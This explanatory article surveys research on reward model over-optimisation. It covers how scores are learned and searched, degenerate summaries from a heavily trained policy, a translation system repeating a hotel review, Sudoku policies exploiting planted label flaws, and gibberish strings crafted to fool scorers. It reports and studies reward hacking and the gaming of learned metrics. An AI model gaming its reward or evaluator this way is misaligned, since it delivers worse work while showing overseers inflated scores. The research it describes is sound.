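# What the highest-scoring outputs of learned reward models look like

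## How a reward model scores an output, and how its top scores are found

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, a single number that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. With a reward model, they can grade millions of answers, then either keep the highest-scoring ones or train another model to produce more like them. The training approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Learned scorers outside RLHF include metrics that rate machine translations, classifiers that flag harmful text, automatic essay graders, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade other models' work.

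The policy is the model that produces the answers. The score the reward model gives an answer is called a proxy score because it stands in for the answer's true quality, which is harder to measure.

Selection and training both favour the highest-scoring outputs, which the usual checks on reward models cover badly. Benchmarks mostly report averages, such as how often the reward model and a person pick the same answer out of two. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defect in the top 1% of answers can decide what a deployed system returns while barely changing any average. Researchers therefore have to examine the highest-scoring outputs directly.

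### Learning a score from pairs of answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) is a clear early example of the recipe. To improve summaries of Reddit posts, the team showed hired labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. They later released 64,832 of these comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise, added a final layer that outputs one number, and adjusted the weights so that the summary the labeller had picked tended to get the higher number. This training used only the labellers' choices, with no target score for any summary.

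The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made. It comes to 0.20 if the labeller picked A and 1.70 if the labeller picked B. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs.

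If we add 100 to both scores, A has 102.0 and B has 100.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the prediction is still 82%. We could add any amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and a different amount for each prompt, without changing the predictions, because both answers in a training pair share a prompt and the added amount cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences. So if an answer to one prompt scores 7 and an answer to another prompt scores 3, the training data provide no evidence that the first answer is better.

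Score differences between prompts usually aren't meaningful because developers usually collect comparisons only between answers to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory doesn't require this restriction, and argues that comparisons across prompts can even improve the labels. With such comparisons in the training data, score differences between prompts would start to be meaningful.

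The zero point is also a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set 0 at the average score of the untrained policy's answers.

A raw score means little on its own because reward models score on different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten public reward models the same prompt and the same set of one-token answers. (A token is the unit of text a language model works with, a word or a piece of one.) The average score was −30.4 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and +16.6 for QRM-Llama3.1-8B. A score of −20 would be about three standard deviations above average on the Skywork model and nearly twelve below average on the other. A "high score" therefore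 means one that is high compared with the scores the same reward model gives other answers to the same prompt.

Two features of the training data affect which outputs score highest. First, the labels are noisy. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Second, the pairs consist of fairly ordinary text, which in that project was mostly human summaries and samples from existing models. The network still scores an answer unlike any of these, but its training data contains no human comparisons of similar answers.

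### Ranking ordinary samples

Four methods can find high-scoring outputs, and they differ mainly in how hard they search. Best-of-N, which searches the least, draws N answers from a fixed policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change which answer is kept.

With no ties, the highest-scoring of N sampled answers falls on average at quantile N/(N+1) of all the answers the policy might give to that prompt (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). For N = 64, that is the 98.5th percentile. The chance that the highest-scoring sample comes from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, a little under half.

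Researchers usually describe the strength of the search by its KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution of answers has moved from another. For a new policy $q$ and the original policy $p$,

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence for a prompt $x$ is an average over the answers $y$ that the new policy gives. Each answer contributes the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so an answer that has become 20 times more probable contributes about 3 nats.

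For best-of-N there is a shortcut. Replace each answer by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1. Under the original policy all ranks are equally likely, and under best-of-N the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. The average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density is $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$, this gives

$$KL = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At N = 64, the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original policy is ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.17 nats. It is about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran. Because the growth is logarithmic, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

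Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps increasing with N. The formula is close to exact when every possible output is so improbable that the N draws rarely include duplicates. This is safe to assume for a paragraph of text, but not for one-word answers.

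The formula also doesn't depend on the reward model. At N = 64, two reward models both give 3.17 nats, even if one selects excellent answers and the other selects rubbish. KL divergence therefore measures the amount of search, not the quality of the answers it finds.

Best-of-N is unlikely to find an answer that the policy would almost never write. If a strange, very high-scoring answer turns up once in a million draws, a search with N = 64 has a 0.006% chance of including it, and a search with N = 60,000 has about a 6% chance. Gui and colleagues point out that a search with budget N depends mostly on the top 1/N of the distribution, and that no finite pool of samples can guarantee what would happen with a larger one. The cost of computing also limits N. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics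 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

However, best-of-N only returns outputs that the policy actually produces, so it is the most relevant search for anyone who wants to know what an ordinary deployment would pick.

### Training a policy on the score

Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the policy itself. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers slightly more probable. Then the cycle repeats from the new starting point. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving too far, so that the quantity the policy is trained to maximise is

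$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

with $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_0$ the original one and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is exactly the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

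Gao and colleagues describe best-of-N as searching "very locally" around the original policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the policy's KL divergence from the original grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, most PPO runs stayed below about 150 nats, while best-of-N with 12,500 samples reached 8.4 nats. Reaching 150 nats with best-of-N would take roughly 10⁶⁵ samples.

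A policy can drift in ways that increase its KL divergence without raising the score, so we can't conclude that PPO searched eighteen times as hard. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods for this reason. Still, reinforcement learning can clearly find answers that the original policy would never have produced in any realistic number of samples. If it goes far enough, true quality can start to fall while the proxy score continues to rise, which is called over-optimisation.

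Training a policy against a reward model can only reinforce answers the policy has produced, so it may miss a high-scoring region that has no gradual path leading to it. A run that has settled on one trick also doesn't show whether a different trick would have scored higher.

### Searching without a policy

If the set of possible answers is small enough, researchers can score all of them instead of sampling. Christian and colleagues used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as the reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. This produces a complete ranking and is certain to find the highest-scoring token, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning can miss it.

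Scoring every output in a set is feasible only if the set is tiny. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token answers. A complete ranking of single words also may not carry over to paragraphs, which are what reward models mostly grade.

A more aggressive way to find high-scoring longer answers is to optimise the text token by token, without requiring it to be fluent. Christian and colleagues did this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm first developed to find strings that break a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string of fixed length, uses the reward model's gradients to propose token swaps that should raise the score, and repeats. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. Searches outside natural language can reach very high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues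 (2026) found nonsense that averaged +33.6 and +43.8 in two versions of their attack, on a reward model that gave GPT-5's answers an average of +17.5 and random tokens about −3.4.

In principle this kind of search can reach any text, but it is not guaranteed to find the maximum, because it improves a string step by step and can get stuck. The bigger problem is that a string no policy would ever write shows that the reward model has a flaw, but not whether best-of-N or a normal training run would ever exploit it. The figure for random tokens matters here because it means that such flaws are not everywhere outside normal language, and finding them takes a search.

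### What to set beside the score

To show that a top-scoring answer found by any of these searches is bad, a study needs a second measurement that wasn't used to choose the answer.

Human ratings are the closest thing to what the reward model is supposed to predict. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones, and separately grade summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Such ratings are expensive, and raters disagree often enough that detecting small differences takes many labels.

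To avoid the cost of human labeling, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then find the "true" quality of any answer with one more network evaluation, which made a search over 60,000 samples practical. Coste and colleagues copied the design and also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Researchers still use gold models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, uses one to judge best-of-N winners for N up to 405.

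A gold model is itself a reward model, so it can share flaws with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, for example, both scores rise as answers get longer, and the change looks like an improvement. Gold-model results are therefore good evidence that two scorers diverge when outputs are optimized against one of them, but weaker evidence of what people would think of the answers.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a learned reward model. Gui and colleagues worked with mathematics problems that have answer keys and programming problems that have tests, so each answer is right or wrong regardless of a scorer's taste. These checks measure only correctness, and many of the things people ask a chatbot for have no answer key.

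Sometimes reading the output is enough to judge it. A reader can tell without a panel of raters that a string of broken tokens is a worse answer than GPT-5's.

Given a search method and a measure of true quality, we can ask two questions about any scorer. The first is whether its highest-scoring outputs are better answers, longer ones, odd ones or nonsense. The second, which is harder to answer, is whether extreme scores have a different cause from ordinary good scores. If a very high score comes from the same mix of quality and luck as an ordinary good score, only with more of both, the best-scoring answers should still be good. If it comes from something that plays no part in ordinary good scores, such as a stock phrase or an empty input, the high score is itself a reason for suspicion.

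## Summaries written by a policy trained too hard on its reward model

The best-known examples of strange high-scoring text come from OpenAI's summarisation project. After building a policy that worked well, Stiennon and colleagues trained others much harder against a reward model to find out when its scores would become useless, and published some of the resulting summaries.

### The summarisation experiment

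The data came from about 3 million Reddit posts with "TL;DR" summaries written by the posters. The team kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, a narrow range that limits the effect of length on quality. More than half of these came from r/relationships, where people describe a problem with someone in their life and ask for advice.

After an ordinary amount of training, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The smaller policy's KL divergence from its starting point was 18 nats.

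For the over-optimisation test, the team used an earlier reward model, also with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons. They varied the KL penalty coefficient. A value of 0.10 gave a policy 3.8 nats from the original, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19. The policy that wrote the published samples was 250 nats away.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a prediction of how often people should prefer a policy's summaries to the human-written ones. The team plotted this prediction against the frequency that labellers actually reported. The actual frequency rose under light optimisation. With more optimisation, it fell further below the prediction, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so people liked the summaries less as their scores rose.

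According to OpenAI's web page about the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. This suggests that quality peaked at scores that very good human summaries also reach, and fell at higher scores.

The reward model's training data help explain why. They included some samples from optimised policies, but none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from its starting point, so the reward model had no human judgements of text like the 250-nat policy's.

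ROUGE, a formula rather than a neural network, has the same problem. It counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When the team ran best-of-N on ROUGE, with N up to 2,048, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### What the over-optimised summaries have in common

The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from the 250-nat policy next to the human-written ones. They read like one complaint with the nouns swapped. Somebody stubbornly does something, despite a reasonable offer, and this is harming several areas of life. The writer swears about it and begs for help. A count of the wording shows how little varies:

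| Feature | Summaries with it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| Three question marks in a row | 8 |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
| "thoght wise" or "thoghtwise" | 8 |
| "dumbass" | 8 |
| "pls" | 8 |
| "want change this" | 7 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| A compromise that somebody has tried | 6 |
| "halp" | 5 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

The summaries mix stiff office phrases such as "reasonable compromise offer" with swearing and text-message spelling, a combination people rarely write. None of the eight contains an "a", "an" or "the". The misspellings are also consistent. "Postponees" appears four times, so the policy had settled on particular strings and was not just producing garbled text.

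Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say that they still reflect the rough gist of the posts. One summary's claim that a landlord hasn't repaired the fridge, for example, is true to the post. However, the template adds a conflict whether or not the post has one. OpenAI shows the full text of a post by a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics and asks if it is too late. An ordinary summary keeps that question. The over-optimised one drops it and claims that the man is stubbornly putting gymnastics off. It also adds harm to his academic progress and a "policy" he wants to change, though the post mentions neither studies nor a policy.

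Parts of the template look like exaggerations of features that good summaries have. Most of the posts ask for advice, so good summaries often end with a request for it. In a separate test, researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories and don't want advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the padded version higher about 66% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about 25% of the time. The constant "pls halp" fits the smaller model's bias. Leaving out articles may also help, since labellers' overall ratings closely tracked how much of the post a summary covered, and dropping small words makes room for more content under a 48-token limit.

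None of this explains "thoghtwise". It is hard to see how that word could contribute to an ordinary good score. This reward model's highest-scoring summaries therefore seem to combine exaggerated versions of real virtues with pure accidents, and the published samples don't show how much each contributed to the score.

### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Human ratings of a few policies show that quality falls, but they are too sparse to fit a formula to the fall. Gao and colleagues could fit one because they used a gold reward model in place of human labellers. In the pairs used to train the proxy reward models, they always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. The policy in most experiments had 1.2 billion parameters. Gold scores below are in standard deviations above the untrained policy's average.

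They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted well, one for each search method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how quickly they shrink. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both constants depend on the reward model and the search method.

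To find the peak for best-of-N, set the slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, to zero. This gives $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and a peak height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, round numbers chosen for illustration, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples:

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
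| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and the gain changes very little near the peak. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose only 5% of it. Losing all of it would take about 24 million samples, which corresponds to $d = 4$.

For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, also illustrative, the peak is at about 20 nats with a gold score of 0.90, and the curve returns to zero at about 148 nats. Both figures are far higher than for best-of-N, as they were in the real experiments. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

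Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit, so it matters that one of them also predicted new results. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

As reward models grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly and the best achievable gold score improved. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with the penalty as without it.

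Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers that had moved away from the kind of text the proxy learned from. Random error in the proxy doesn't account for it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing the highest proxy score selects partly for luck. The winner's gold score therefore tends to be lower than its proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average.

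### What the gold model misses

The paper lists best-of-N winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At N = 3,000, it was a definition of a bore hole, and at N = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with the highest proxy score so far and a gold score of 0.55.

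So the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. It rated the answer at N = 30,000 highest, while anyone who knows the riddle would choose the one at N = 10. One riddle can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show how a gold model's own errors can distort the measurement. Gao and colleagues also warn that the labels behind the gold model may not match what people wanted.

The winning answers also look nothing like the OpenAI summaries. They are wrong but fluent and calm, because best-of-N can only choose among answers an ordinary policy writes. This riddle is the only top-scoring answer the paper shows; it measures the rest. Its curves are good evidence of when a gold score falls, but little evidence of what the answers are like when it does.

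### The curve on newer reward models

Later researchers have mostly found the same rise and fall. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a current textbook, presents it as a pattern that recurs in RLHF training runs.

Quality can fall in this way without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality for these methods and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. But the best-of-N formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact equation for it.

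Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. They studied how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$ in the training data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe cleanly. When the labels had no noise, the height was close to linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99. The peak therefore rises very slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

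Their theory is that M comparisons can at best identify the top answer among a number of answers roughly proportional to M, and the best of M draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \log M}$ standard deviations above the average. Searching harder than the data can support then adds risk without adding quality. However, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ fit the measurements almost equally well (R² of 0.992 against 0.990 for the smallest proxy), and the fits describe only the height of the peak, not the fall after it.

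A policy's gold rating can fall steeply when it is trained against an LLM judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories that a judge model would prefer. In one run, where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, in which a 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons.

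That judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Judges that did this were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately, but they were not safer to optimise against. Policies trained on the judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings and then lost 60 points on average, compared with 130 for policies trained on the reasoning judges.

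It is less clear how much of this reflects story quality. The gold scorer was a language model trained on Reddit votes, and the judges were trained on its labels. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the two groups' best outputs, it chose the immediate-answer group in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

Their results also complicate the finding that policy size hardly matters. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold score at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the smaller policies peaked near the end of training. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured optimization by KL divergence rather than training steps, but a developer who copies a stopping point from a smaller model could easily stop too late.

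Another recent variant scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of giving a single overall score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested policies on questions unlike those in training. For medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. For science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

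Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. Such a proxy scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-N under it can't make answers systematically worse. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which, depending on the conditions, quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation is pushing towards.

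### Gradual decline or a sudden switch

All these curves are smooth, but they are averages over many prompts, so individual answers can still change abruptly. In the riddle, the tornado answer remained through a tenfold increase in N before a completely different sentence replaced it.

Reinforcement learning can produce a real drift. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which covers a legal-reasoning model, accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at training step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Over the same steps, a score for how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.89 to 0.92 to 0.94. With only 84 questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by several points, but the full run of 476 steps leaves little doubt about the direction. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed the other way. Its answers had gained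 citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. (Growing length is common in chat models too.)

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a change that looks more like a sudden switch. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, and training collapsed. The policy's internal activations also differed clearly between eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones. This fits a separate mode of writing, although comparing only normal and over-optimised answers can't show how quickly the policy moved from one to the other.

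The OpenAI summaries have the same gap, because the appendix has samples only from ordinary policies at 14 and 18 nats and from the 250-nat policy. The stock complaint could therefore have developed gradually or suddenly.

Stock text can also come to dominate a policy's outputs before the gold score falls. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold scorer compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect the repetition across the full set, though a person reading twenty of the stories would have noticed it immediately.

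## Phrases from the training data that become the best answer to everything

The stock complaint in OpenAI's summaries changed a little with each post, but in machine translation, training on a learned scorer has led a system to translate hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same text.

The scorers here are translation metrics, most of which compare a system's output with a reference translation written by a person. Researchers designed them to rank finished systems but can also use them to train a system, just as OpenAI used a reward model to train its summariser.

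Giving the same sentence for every input could score well even before metrics were neural networks. BLEU, a formula from 2002, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with its references. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched a video dataset's training captions for the sentence that would get the best BLEU score if a system gave it for every video. "A man is playing" scored 30.6, while the best captioning system of the time scored 47.9. Each video had up to 41 reference captions, so a common phrase was likely to match some of them.

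### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, looked for such texts under newer metrics. They took small translation systems already trained on human translations and trained each further on a single metric. Of the metrics, BLEU and BERTScore match the output's words against the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They tested translation in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish.

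The method was minimum risk training. For a source sentence $x$ with reference $y$, the system proposes 12 candidate translations $\hat{y}$, the metric scores them, and training lowers

$$\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y}|x)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the system gives a candidate and $\Delta$ is a penalty that grows as the metric's score falls. The sum gets smaller when probability moves from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones. The reference enters only through the metric, and this objective has no penalty for drifting away from the original system.

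For English to German, the scores changed as follows between the start of this training and the point where the chosen metric peaked:

| Metric used for training | Its own score | BLEU | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +5% | +4% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −574% | −397% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +13% | +11% |
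| UniTE | +19% | −32% | +3% | +19% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the score went from positive to negative.)

The system trained on BLEURT had mostly stopped translating. It gave the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version that differs by one capital letter for another 386, together 36% of the test set. The review praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, then praises both again in slightly different words. It also twice uses the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). Like "thoghtwise" in the OpenAI summaries, this is a consistent error that seems to have nothing to do with quality.

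The rest of the output was repetitive too. Yan and colleagues measured its variety as entropy and got 6.58 bits, about the same as choosing at random among 96 sentences. The human translations had 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

A hotel review scores 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." These mismatches should be easy to detect, since BLEURT compares the output only with the reference.

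Under BARTScore, the German-to-English system wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. Its two most frequent outputs, which appeared 141 and 137 times, differ only in how many times they repeat the word.

How badly a system collapsed depended on the language. Training on BLEURT also cut BLEU by 97% for English to Chinese and by 51% for English to Finnish. It did little harm in the three directions into English, and COMET rose in all three. BARTScore caused a collapse in every direction except Finnish to English.

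COMET and UniTE did not cause a collapse in any translation direction. Training on them did lower BLEU, by up to 39% in English to German for a version of UniTE that also reads the source. Yan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that these systems were choosing different words with the same meaning, but they had no human raters to confirm it. COMET and UniTE also start from the same pretrained network, XLM-RoBERTa, so their agreement is fairly weak evidence that the translations are good. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a flaw that all the metrics share.

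COMET does have universal translations. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, found one by searching token by token. COMET gave this garbled string an average score of 79.1 on an English-to-Japanese test set, compared with 71.4 for a real translation system. So ordinary training didn't reach such a text in the stable runs, even though one exists.

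### Where the phrases came from

The English–German training corpus contains many hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues print nine, all of which say the room was clean and comfortable. They argue that a system can easily produce text it has seen so often, even when the source sentence is about something else. Once a review appears among the 12 candidates, BLEURT gives it a high score and training makes it more probable.

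This explains why the system could produce a hotel review, but not why BLEURT scored it so highly. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data also contributed, because it draws on similar corpora and adds a large amount of artificial data. They didn't test this, count the reviews, or retrain without them.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. The German-to-English system learned from the same corpus, which includes the English side of the same reviews, yet training it on BLEURT caused no collapse. BLEURT must therefore have a weakness in scoring German text that is smaller or absent in English.

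The explanation for BARTScore is different. A metric based on probability gives higher scores to text that is easy to predict, and after several repetitions of "Mallorca!" another one is easy to predict. Yan and colleagues tested a variant that measures how probable the reference is given the output. Systems trained on it found universal suffixes, strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score. Reversing the direction of the probability therefore changed how systems exploited the metric but didn't stop them, which supports the idea that the problem lies in scoring by probability.

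### Five hundred wrong labels out of a million

It is hard to isolate a cause in real corpora. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) planted flaws in a reward model's training data and observed how they affected a policy. In their Sudoku task, the policy sees the first 36 to 80 cells of a completed 9×9 grid, in reading order, and has to write the rest. It is easy to check whether the result is valid, so true quality is known exactly.

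The reward model was a small classifier that estimated the probability that a grid was valid. It learned from 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the data) were actually invalid. Those 500 grids all ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did.

The classifier was right 99.3% of the time on held-out grids from the same source, but it classified all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues gave it as valid. When they then trained the policy on the classifier's scores with reinforcement learning, about 85% of the outputs soon ended in 7. The average score rose above 0.8, which should mean that about 80% of the grids were valid, but the actual share never reached 15%. A policy trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 invalid ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

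The design makes the trick unusually easy to learn. About one in nine ordinary Sudoku grids ends in 7, but Pang and colleagues left all of those out, so the classifier saw no example contradicting the rule that a final 7 means "valid". The same number of random errors would have had no common feature for it to learn. Pang and colleagues chose this set-up to imitate systematic mistakes, such as labellers consistently misjudging a rare topic. They also tuned the KL penalty to get the highest proxy score. The experiment shows that a tiny share of errors can be enough to cause this failure, but not how often it does.

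Two more Sudoku experiments produced the same failure without any wrong labels:

| Cause | Planted flaw | Classifier accuracy | Valid outputs during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation error | 500 invalid grids labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Spurious correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% |
| Domain shift | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

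In the spurious correlation experiment, the classifier could do very well by checking only the last row. The policy learned to write a last row without repeats and got the rest wrong. In the domain shift experiment, the classifier wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1. It accepted 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number, because its training data included no such grids.

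Pang and colleagues found similar failures in real translation data. They trained a scorer on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors word by word. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as free of error, and a translation system trained with this scorer put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. In another run, the system overused "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the data but was marked correct about 95% of the time. It began writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, it overused "in accordance with". Because the same method and data produced a different stock phrase each time, it is hard to predict the phrase or to fix the problem by banning words.

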